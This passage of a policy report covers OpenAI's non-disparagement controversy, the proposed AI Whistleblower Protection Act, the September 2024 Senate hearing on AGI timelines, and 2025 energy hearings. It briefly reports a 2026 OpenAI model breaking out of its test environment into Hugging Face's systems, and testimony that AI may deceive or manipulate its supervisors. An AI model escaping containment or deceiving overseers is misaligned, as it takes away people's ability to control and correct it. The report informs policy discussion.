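Vox exposed the agreement on May 17, 2024. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Within a week, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for this reversal, since the law offered little help.

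OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat could still have kept former employees quiet. Because the terms were secret, a senator before May 2024 could not have known that some of them stood to lose most of their savings by speaking. The senator might reasonably have taken some comfort from how few former employees contradicted Altman in public.

The reversal allowed former staff to criticize OpenAI, but they still owed the company confidentiality. This is probably part of why Saunders relied on a public announcement for his most striking evidence of progress.

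### The letter, the complaint and the senators' questions

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including every signer who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed it.

The signers, who included Saunders and Kokotajlo, asked AI companies for four commitments:

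- not to use contracts or vested pay to stop criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed

The last request is the most demanding for a company, since it would sometimes excuse the release of confidential material. The signers accepted that staff should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. A company could object that each employee would be deciding alone whether a channel was adequate. The signers in effect replied that companies could remove this problem by creating an adequate channel.

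They also wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the financial incentives against oversight. OpenAI's board had failed to remove Altman seven months earlier, which gave readers a recent example. The letter did not mention AGI by name or give any dates, and its argument does not depend on when dangerous AI is expected.

In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up SEC whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the SEC, whether or not a particular employee actually stayed silent. The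 complainants therefore did not need to show that the agreements had silenced anyone. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms.

People worried about catastrophic AI took the odd step of complaining to a financial regulator about the wording of OpenAI's contracts, presumably because there was a rule on that subject that OpenAI could have broken.

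Five senators wrote to Altman on July 22: Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont, Angus King of Maine, and Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee. They asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and let government agencies test its next major model before release. They also asked about OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence, the problem its Superalignment team worked on.

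Altman replied publicly on August 1 that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and was arranging early access for the government's AI Safety Institute. He restated the computing pledge as a fifth of computing power for safety efforts "across the entire company", which is easier to meet because almost any work that makes a product behave better can count as a safety effort.

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a long-serving Republican member of the Judiciary Committee, also wrote to Altman at the start of August. He raised the allegation that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive and asked to see the company's employment and severance contracts. Grassley had helped write earlier whistleblower laws, and nine months later he introduced the bill that is the most direct legislative result of the affair.

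### Why a careless test may break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Congress has instead protected particular workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal. Enron's collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Most of these laws protect only employees who report something illegal. That works in banking, where many dangerous things are illegal, but it works badly in an industry with few rules, as Toner pointed out in an exchange that Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) transcribed. She said an insider would have to guess whether a worry was enough of a financial matter for the SEC.

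Suppose a tester at a private AI company in San Francisco has six weeks to find out whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A rival announces a launch date, and her managers cut the test to one week. She thinks the result is now nearly useless. No federal statute requires the test, so the company has probably broken no federal law by rushing it. She wants to tell someone in government without losing her job.

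The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That standard would suit an AI company employee whose test of a model revealed such a danger, but the act would protect her only if she worked for the government, for example at a federal laboratory.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff of publicly traded companies, and of their contractors, who report fraud against shareholders. Her employer has no publicly traded stock, and a hasty test is not in itself a fraud. If the executives told investors that the test was complete, she might have a securities complaint, and Dodd-Frank could protect her for taking it to the SEC. Her protection would then depend on what the company had told its investors, and hardly at all on how dangerous the model was. Rule 21F-17 would bar the company from using a contract to keep her away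 from the SEC, but it would not make a safety concern a securities violation.

State law would have given her little protection in 2024. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who name New York as the exception. California partly filled the gap with SB 53, an AI safety law whose protections took effect in January 2026. It covers warnings about a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A biological weapon could plausibly meet that threshold, but a chatbot that encourages one user at a time to stop taking medicine might never meet it in any single incident, however many people it harmed in total.

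SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company had promised a six-week test in that document, cutting it to one week might be a violation that she could report. But the law protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the tester qualifies, but an engineer who saw the same email may not.

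The example is invented, but something close to it happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity tests and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

### What Grassley's bill would cover

Grassley, by then chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. His original cosponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Klobuchar and Schatz and the Republicans Blackburn and Hawley. Klobuchar, Blackburn and Hawley had questioned the former insiders in September 2024. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House version.

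The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It would also protect those who report a failure, even a legal one, "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions would be enough, even if it proved mistaken.

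The tester could take her concern to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act on it. If the company punished her, she could complain to the Department of Labor, and after 180 days without a final decision she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and other compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into private arbitration first.

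The employee would also have to show why the company had punished her. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The bill would make such cases somewhat easier to bring, since an employee would need to show only that the warning was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the employer would then have to justify its decision.

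The bill covers information given to a committee of Congress, so an insider could make a protected disclosure at a hearing. But an employee who said only that "AGI is plausible in three years" might have no claim, because that forecast describes neither a violation nor a failure to respond to a danger. The claim would be stronger if the employee added that the company had no adequate plan for controlling such a system, though a judge might still question whether a danger three years away is "specific".

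In the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the sponsors described an industry moving rapidly or "at breakneck speed", but none of them mentioned AGI or a date. Obernolte called the protection of people who report AI security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security". That view doesn't depend on any forecast, because foreign spies would like to steal today's models too.

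### Objections from both directions

Gitau and colleagues, who want the bill to pass, offer the most detailed criticism of it. They object mainly to the words about failing to respond appropriately, which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the tester would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could cite almost any response, such as the one-week test, in its defense. This seems a little too pessimistic, because the bill protects her if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond properly, so she would not have to prove the failure. But nobody knows how courts would read the phrase, and they could take years to settle it, which is too long for an employee deciding whether to risk her career.

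The bill would also have helped Kokotajlo less than its history suggests. He wanted to be free to warn the public, but the bill protects only reports to officials and within the company. It would make non-disparagement agreements unenforceable against those reports, but companies could still ask people to sign them, and many who signed would presumably assume the agreements were binding. Gitau and colleagues propose following the SEC's approach by forbidding agreements that discourage protected reports.

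Another weakness of the bill is that it doubles back pay without saying whether unvested equity counts, a question courts have not settled. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. That leaves roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of one year's pay in doubt. They think the bill would probably let people recover vested equity, the kind that OpenAI had threatened to cancel.

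Some of the best-placed witnesses would have no protection against the company they reported on. AI developers often let outside organizations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them, and a researcher at one of these organizations is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Congress made a similar mistake in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Grassley and Leahy, who wrote its whistleblower section, later complained that the Labor Department had read the section narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010.

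Employers, on the other hand, have reason to worry that the bill reaches too far. It applies to any business engaged in commerce, and its definition of AI covers most systems that learn from data, except common products like word processors that merely contain some AI. An insurer or a hospital chain could face claims under it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, briefed clients on the bill in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), four weeks after Grassley introduced it. Employers might fear that staff who lose an ordinary argument about a product will present it as a public danger. But judges have some experience with such cases, because federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades. The bill also limits who may receive a report, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

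AI companies have been less visible in the debate. All six endorsers that Grassley's office named when the bill was introduced were advocacy groups, and more than 20 public interest organizations wrote to Congress in support that June. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, so at least one large developer can accept a narrower form of whistleblower protection.

### Nineteen months without a vote

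The Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which handles employment law, rather than to Grassley's own committee. This was a disadvantage for the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed six cosponsors, only one of whom sat on the 23-member labor committee. In July, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill as in committee, with no recorded activity since the day Grassley introduced it.

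That June, Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so it attracts proposals that can't get a vote alone. Many other amendments competed with theirs, and the Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists at least 90 that senators submitted that day.

The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, 216 to 212. In the Senate, a motion to take up the bill failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate might enter final negotiations with only the text its Armed Services Committee had written. That text would not include amendments still awaiting floor debate unless the negotiators added them.

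Obernolte has meanwhile put whistleblower protections into a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years. The defense bill had not passed by November 17, when the columnist Todd Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to finish it without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. Grassley's own bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

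## The September 2024 Senate hearing with former OpenAI, Google and Meta staff

In September 2024, two former OpenAI employees testified to Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee alongside former employees of Google and Meta. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticize it. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. Blumenthal's office said in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that senators would discuss how to protect consumers from AI and hear about the witnesses' experience in the industry.

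Toner had dealt with AGI as a director of OpenAI, and Saunders as a researcher there studying how people might control AI smarter than themselves. The other two witnesses had spent their careers on existing problems. David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on teams that handled election interference and responsible AI. He had since helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

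In *Written Testimony*, Margaret Mitchell (2024), who started Google's Ethical AI team, traced her concerns to 2015, when she showed her own system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal. The fire had injured dozens of people, but the system commented on how great it was because its training data leaned toward cheerful remarks.

### Ten or twenty years, or three

In her written statement, Toner named seven companies with the explicit goal of building AGI: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. In her spoken testimony, she named only the first three and said that many people there thought they "might" reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, while some believed it "could be" one to three years away. Her written statement gave the same two ranges for insiders' expectations but used the firmer word "achievable".

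She also made one claim of her own about timing, writing that even if the shortest estimates proved wrong, people should see human-level AI in the next decade or two as "a real possibility" and start preparing now. This claim is much weaker than a forecast of one to three years and much harder to dispute.

Toner explained that insiders thought this way because ChatGPT's makers had been pursuing the same approach for years and expected it to keep producing results, while the public may have seen ChatGPT as a one-off leap. Amodei made the same argument in 2023, with figures. Both versions leave open how much improvement AGI would require.

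Saunders called AGI "plausible" in as little as three years, and he is the witness people most often quote for that timeline. At the end of the hearing, he put "at least a 10% chance" on something catastrophically dangerous within about the same time. He then added, according to Hendrix's transcript, "it's probably going to be longer".

He introduced the 10% estimate with "when I thought about this" and then immediately explained why he hadn't felt comfortable staying at OpenAI. It sounds like he made the estimate when he was deciding whether to resign, in which case the three years began around February 2024 rather than at the hearing. He also said that a lot of people inside OpenAI would talk about similar things. This supports Toner's report, but only for OpenAI, which was one of her seven companies and which both of them had left.

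### What Saunders's evidence shows

As his main evidence of rapid progress, Saunders said that o1 had won a gold medal in an international programming competition he had spent years training for in high school.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that a version of the model passed the gold medal threshold at the International Olympiad in Informatics when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, compared with 50 for human contestants. Under the ordinary rules, the system finished in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). OpenAI had published the higher submission limit before the hearing, so Senate staff could have found it, but nobody asked Saunders about it.

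OpenAI's models had still improved a lot. The company also tested them in simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming website, with only ten submissions allowed per problem. GPT-4o, its main model until then, reached the 11th percentile of human competitors, while the version of o1 prepared for the olympiad did better than 93% of them. An OpenAI system did not reach the gold medal level at the olympiad within the human limits on time and submissions until about a year after Saunders described the achievement.

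How much these contest results bear on AGI depends on how far skill at contests carries over to other work. A contest problem takes a few hours at most, comes with exact instructions, and has an answer that a computer can check, whereas most jobs covered by OpenAI's definition of AGI have vague goals and slow feedback. People who accept the same contest results can therefore reasonably expect AGI soon or decades from now, depending on whether they think the methods behind o1 will also work on long, vague tasks. Saunders did not specify the "significant gaps to close" that he mentioned, and no senator asked him about them.

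Saunders also held this view before o1 came out. In *Scoop*, a post from around the time of the June 2024 open letter, Marcus wrote that Saunders thought AGI within a few years was at least somewhat plausible. The new model may have made him more confident, but it can't have been his original reason. His other reasons presumably came from what he had seen at OpenAI, which his duty of confidentiality would have made hard to discuss.

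Saunders said that o1 was the first system to show steps toward a biological weapons risk, since it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Experts need such help least, and when Blumenthal questioned him later, Saunders said the more serious danger would come from models that could help novices, which OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes as high-risk. His testimony on biology fits Amodei's 2023 warning that such risks would grow within two to three years, and it suggests that a catastrophe might happen before AGI. That may be why he gave his 10% estimate for a dangerous system rather than for AGI.

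The rest of his testimony was about whether OpenAI was prepared. He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. If OpenAI had built AGI under those conditions, others might soon have had it too.

OpenAI's disbanding of the Superalignment team is harder to interpret. Saunders said the team had been working out how to control AGI systems as it went along, "a terrifying prospect" when the result could be catastrophic. If OpenAI's managers expected AGI within three years, it seems odd that they didn't protect that team above all others. Perhaps they expected AGI later than their employees did, or perhaps they expected it soon but thought reaching it before their competitors mattered more. The second possibility is closer to Saunders's own explanation. He told Blumenthal that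 OpenAI was reluctant to do anything that slowed its researchers down, and that it often promised customers a release date before working out how much safety testing would fit.

### Policies for an unknown date

Toner designed her proposals around not knowing how long there was to prepare. She wanted measures that would be useful if powerful AI arrived soon and would also help with the problems that AI was already causing:

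- rules requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, tests, internal use of models and real-world incidents
- public money for research on how to measure AI and make it safe
- independent audits, with a federal authority to license the auditors
- protection for whistleblowers
- faster hiring of technical experts into government
- clearer rules on who is liable when AI does harm

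She also wrote that Congress should prepare to tighten oversight as AI advanced, "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". She pointed to if-then commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Saunders favored the same approach. Such commitments, like the licensing threshold Altman proposed in 2023, do not require agreement on when AI will reach a given ability.

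The weakness of Toner's argument is that measures that would help on any timeline might not be enough on a short one. Setting up a profession of licensed auditors would probably take years. Auditors would have time to learn the job if AGI were fifteen years away, but if the engineers who expect it soonest were right, it might arrive before any were licensed. Toner did call the six measures "basic first steps", so she was not claiming they would be sufficient.

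When Blumenthal invited predictions, Harris replied that the date "might not be that important for you". Stuart Russell, his colleague at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from wiping out humanity. Harris, a sociologist who worked on bias, elections and harm to children, found it hard to decide whether he agreed with them. But he found almost no disagreement on policy. They all wanted liability, licensing, registration and provenance, meaning ways to show whether content came from a person or from AI.

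One way to test Harris's claim is to ask whether each of the hearing's main proposals would be worth adopting if AGI were decades away, and what would change if it were about three years away.

| Proposal | Worth adopting if AGI is decades away? | What changes if AGI is about three years away |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content | Yes, since convincing fakes already exist | Almost nothing |
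| Whistleblower protection | Yes | The warnings become more urgent, but the law can stay the same |
| Clear liability for harm | Yes | It helps less with the worst cases, because a lawsuit comes after the damage |
| Disclosure of training data and test results | Yes | Officials also need to know about models that companies use only internally |
| Research on measuring and controlling AI | Yes | The results may come too late unless funding rises quickly |
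| Hiring experts into government | Yes | Agencies need the people almost at once |
| Licenses for developers | Yes for uses that are already risky, such as facial recognition | The licensing agency has to be working within three years |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, with stricter rules once a model has them | Yes, though they would find less at first | Regulators need to settle the tests and the rules before the next few models |
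| Strong security against theft of models | Partly, as protection for trade secrets | A thief could take AGI |

Harris was right that none of the proposals on his list is a waste of effort if AGI is far off. But the timeline affects how much each one should cost, how strict it should be and which should come first, and Congress has to decide all three before it can write a law. A committee that expected AGI in 2027 would start with security and testing, while one that expected it in 2045 could reasonably start with watermarks, even though they do nothing to stop an AI system from helping someone make a weapon.

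The agreement that Harris described also depends on which policies people consider. Nobody on the panel proposed stopping or pausing AI development. In 2023, Bourgon had proposed a coalition whose members would hold off building smarter-than-human AI. Few people would support that unless they thought such AI was both dangerous and reasonably close, so Russell's guests and a specialist in election deepfakes might well disagree about it.

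Harris had some support from outside the hearing. Marcus, who had told the subcommittee in 2023 that AGI might be fifty years away, rejected Saunders's timeline but fully agreed with him that the world needed to work out how to govern AI before the next big advance, whenever it came.

### Mitchell's objection

When Blumenthal asked about human-level AI, Mitchell said she did not know what the phrase meant. She could make sense of a system that does well on many different tasks that people do and care about, but she thought it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result basically like a human.

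In her written statement, Mitchell argued that calling a system "general purpose" only means that the speaker has not specified what it is for. She wrote that developers collect enormous amounts of data that happen to cover many tasks, and the system picks up some of those tasks as a side effect. She also argued that machines do not learn as people do, and compared training a model to pressing dough into a mold.

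Mitchell's objection weakens forecasts that use Toner's definition of AGI more than those that use OpenAI's, such as Saunders's. Under OpenAI's definition, people can at least list the jobs in an economy and check which ones AI can do, although they would argue about the list. Following Mitchell's own way of thinking, the senators could have asked better questions that events can settle, such as when an AI system would be able to run a month-long software project unsupervised or guide a novice through making a pathogen.

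Mitchell also wanted developers to build separate systems for specific tasks instead, which would be easier to analyze and control. The programming olympiad offers limited evidence of how likely they are to do that. In 2024 OpenAI prepared a special version of its model for the competition and missed a medal under the normal rules. In 2025 it entered a group of general-purpose models with no special training and reached gold medal level. Mitchell's argument was about control, so these results don't refute it, but companies have little reason to choose narrow systems if general ones perform better on the same tasks.

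Mitchell also disagreed with Saunders about where dangerous behavior comes from, though neither raised this at the hearing. She wrote that if an AI system activated weapons while giving a deceptive explanation, it need not come as a surprise, because such behavior is most likely when the training data contain something similar. She argued that researchers could therefore predict both current and catastrophic harms by studying the data carefully. Like Harris, she concluded that the solutions to both were largely the same.

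Saunders expected future systems to find "novel" ways to manipulate the people supervising them. If he is right, examining the training data, as Mitchell proposed, will not be enough. OpenAI had trained o1 partly by rewarding it for good answers, and a system that learns by trial and error can discover methods that were not in any of the examples. Mitchell acknowledged that experts disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their training data, but her proposal depends on the answer more than her testimony suggested.

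### What the seven senators asked

The hearing took place seven weeks before the presidential election. Seven senators asked questions, and senators kept leaving to vote or attend other hearings.

Blumenthal began with the companies' conduct, asking Harris whether safety teams had shrunk across the industry. Harris replied that at least two of the biggest technology companies internally told a story in which the companies are people running from a bear, and the bear is the regulators. A company only has to outrun the slowest runner, which means being able to point to a competitor that is doing worse on safety.

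Blumenthal then asked Toner why she had written that internal guardrails were fragile when money was at stake. She described a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases. She said that in the board's early days, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. She also mentioned concerns from inside OpenAI that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o the day before a Google event.

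Hawley read out Altman's assurance to the subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI tested its systems extensively, consulted outside experts and monitored the results, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's work could accurately be described that way, but that the real issue was who decided how much was enough. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough. Toner said that depended entirely on how fast the research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. Her answer is the best argument against Harris's view that the date does not matter.

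This was the obvious moment to ask what those predictions were and who at OpenAI believed them, though Toner might have had to decline to answer because she owed OpenAI confidentiality. Hawley was conscious of the time and asked his last question about China instead.

He said that witnesses had spent a year and a half telling the subcommittee that America must not lose the race to China and that Congress should therefore do little or nothing. He asked Toner, who had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI, to explain why that was wrong. She replied that China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily, was scrambling to keep up with the United States, and faced economic trouble and American controls on chip exports. She added that regulation did not have to slow innovation. She cited surveys showing that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, and said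 that sensible rules that increased trust in AI could help American companies.

Her point about regulation is the more durable of the two, because China's position could change within months. But neither point deals with the hardest version of the argument, in which AGI is one to three years away and whoever builds it first gains a large military advantage. In that case, even a good rule might matter a great deal if it delayed American companies by six months. Saunders came closer to an answer near the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the whole panel about innovation and China. He said that a country can't keep a lead without being very careful about security, and that if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, both countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid of what the other might do with it. That argument gets stronger as the timeline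 gets shorter. No senator pursued it, and none asked whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that would have let its staff steal GPT-4.

Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked whether the government could regulate an industry it did not understand. He compared AI with the Manhattan Project, which the government had paid for, staffed and run itself. Mitchell thought agencies could hire the right people but noted that big technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. Harris suggested raising salaries and giving more money to the government's AI Safety Institute.

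Senator Alex Padilla of California asked about that institute's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would let it test their models before and after release. Toner welcomed the agreements, though she had not seen the details and thought outsiders would find it hard to tell how well the agreements worked. Padilla also asked Mitchell why it mattered that nobody could say how training data affect a model, and she compared the problem to baking without knowing what the eggs do.

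Senator Kennedy wanted the proposals in plain terms, telling the witnesses that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about" and that often he didn't either. He got Harris to agree that a company should tell people when they are dealing with a robot, and that a license would require a code of behavior. When he asked why existing liability law was not good enough, Toner said it was very unclear how that law applied to AI.

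Klobuchar asked about journalists whose work AI companies use without payment, and about deepfakes of candidates. Two of her bills on election deepfakes had cleared the Rules Committee, and she complained that Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding them up. She was trying to get a law passed before November, so she had little reason to ask about 2027.

Blackburn began with privacy and Meta's plan to train its AI on British users' posts. She then asked Toner about the difference between intelligence and agency, or systems that think and systems that act, and whether it mattered for AGI. This was probably the best technical question of the afternoon, since OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems that act on their own. Blumenthal was the only other senator to mention AGI.

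Toner said that companies were already turning chatbots into agents by adding a little software. She described the agents as still basic but said that, as far as she knew, every top AI company was working on them. The first goal was something like an assistant that could book a flight. A more distant goal, which she attributed to Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, was a system that could turn roughly $100,000 into $1 million. Blackburn, who had run over her time, did not ask how long that might take.

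Blumenthal used his second round to ask about whistleblowers, promotion, California's election bills, sexual images of children and open-source models. During that round, Harris criticized Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, for continuing to host versions of an image generator whose training data had included child sexual abuse material. Mitchell said she had not known and would follow up.

### From "some" insiders to "the latest prediction"

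In his opening statement, Blumenthal called one to three years "the latest prediction," using the same figures as Toner's written testimony but changing their meaning. Toner said that many insiders held one view and some held another at the same time. The word "latest" suggested that a newer estimate had replaced an older one and that AGI had moved closer. Blumenthal also left out who held the view. He may have been encouraged by Saunders's written statement, which also mentioned three years. Toner gave her own version a few minutes later and did not correct him.

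At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal agreed with Harris that the date was not that important. He said he would not believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years, and compared such reassurance to assuming that the next pandemic was a century away. This is a sensible attitude to preparing for disasters, but it meant that no forecast could have changed his mind about what to do, because he treated a short forecast as a reason to act and dismissed a long one in advance.

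Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found the same habit in senators' statements about AI's benefits. She studied all six hearings in the subcommittee's series, about 15 hours of testimony, and sorted passages by theme. Altman had told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Two months later, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach concludes that senators often dropped the caveats from what industry witnesses told them. She gives examples rather than a count, and she is openly skeptical of the industry, so her study doesn't show how common the habit was. But it makes it less likely that Blumenthal exaggerated only the dangers, since he seems to have overstated the benefits too.

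The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* cut Saunders's words "I believe it is plausible" from the quotation in its headline but printed his full sentence in the article. Geeky Gadgets, a consumer technology site, reported that Saunders had revealed that OpenAI was closer to AGI than people had thought. He made no such comparison, and he did not say which company might build AGI in as little as three years.

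TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* kept both Saunders's "plausible" and the gaps that remained, but it reported Toner's testimony less accurately. It said that many AI companies thought they could reach AGI "soon", and it ran two of her sentences together in a quotation, omitting both of her time ranges. One of these, 10 or 20 years, was the more common view among insiders, as she described it.

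In an essay for TIME the following month, Colson kept the word "may" when describing Saunders's view. He also suggested that the hearing might have changed minds in Washington, where most policymakers had dismissed AGI as hype. He quoted Hawley and Blumenthal in support, but Hawley's quotation was about the witnesses' lack of a financial motive, not AGI. That left Blumenthal as the only evidence of a change of mind, and he had already been saying much the same thing in July 2023.

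Some observers of the hearing paid little attention to AGI timelines. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024), published the same day, opened with the need for oversight and then turned to OpenAI's poor security. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, listed AGI among the senators' concerns, mainly in connection with war and biological weapons, but gave no timeline. The attendee took away recommendations for whistleblower protection, research and training, and independent oversight. Whistleblower Network News concentrated on the whistleblowers. People who came with a policy in mind seem to have found support for it whether or not they cared when AGI would arrive, much as Harris had predicted.

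Senators could have used written questions after the hearing to ask Saunders what probability he meant by "plausible", or to ask Toner roughly how many insiders expected AGI within three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing has the four witnesses' statements but no follow-up questions or answers. The committee's printed record of a September 2023 hearing in the same series, however, includes written answers from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Senators may have sent questions in 2024 that the committee never published, but the public record contains no further explanation of either forecast.

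## The spring 2025 hearings on energy, trade secrets and competition with China

In September 2024, Hawley complained that witnesses kept citing the race with China as a reason for Congress to do little about AI. By the following spring, that race was the official subject of hearings. Republicans now controlled both chambers, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and, according to the company, cost less to develop. Between April 9 and May 8, three committees heard from people who had led AI companies or sat on their boards. At the first two hearings, witnesses used short timelines to argue for building power plants, guarding trade secrets and letting the government see what the companies were doing. At the third, Altman warned Congress against slowing the industry down.

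### Schmidt and Wang on energy and data

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was invited to testify because of a talk he gave at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, which he wrote with Henry Kissinger. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, heard the talk. According to the official record, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), Guthrie left with "a sense of mission" and decided that the full committee should hear Schmidt. Forty-nine members attended the hearing on April 9.

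Schmidt made three statements about timing in his first five minutes. He said that within a year the industry would have AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students, which is the easiest of the three statements to check. He said of human-level intelligence that "some people think it is within 3 to 4 years". Like Toner in 2024, he was reporting what other people believed, and he did not say whether he agreed. He then said the industry believed that superintelligence could arrive within a decade.

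He wanted electricity above all. Companies were planning data centers that would each need 10 gigawatts, as much as ten typical nuclear plants produce. He thought the most likely estimate was that data centers would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He also said many people expected the industry's share of American generation to rise from 3% to 99%, probably a slip for 9%, the figure that Representative Rick Allen of Georgia cited for 2030. He asked for energy of every kind, faster permits, federal authority to push transmission lines through, and more visas for skilled immigrants.

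Much of what was on that list would come too late for the AI Schmidt was describing. He said that transmission projects take 18 years on average, that even a "fast" approval for a small nuclear reactor takes 12, and that fusion power would not be abundant until 2040 or 2045. Representative Scott Peters of California had heard from an energy company that a new gas plant now takes five years and a solar plant less than one. If human-level AI was three or four years away, the committee should have concentrated on solar power with batteries and on keeping old plants open, unless it could drastically cut the other delays. Because Schmidt asked for everything at once, members could use his testimony to support either the gas and nuclear power that Republicans favored or the clean energy tax credits that Democrats were defending.

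Schmidt's energy request also depends less on AGI than it seems. He told Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York that demand was growing because AI was moving from chatbots to reasoning systems, which repeat their calculations thousands of times. Those systems already existed, and their owners would need the power even if progress stopped well short of human level, provided enough customers wanted to use them.

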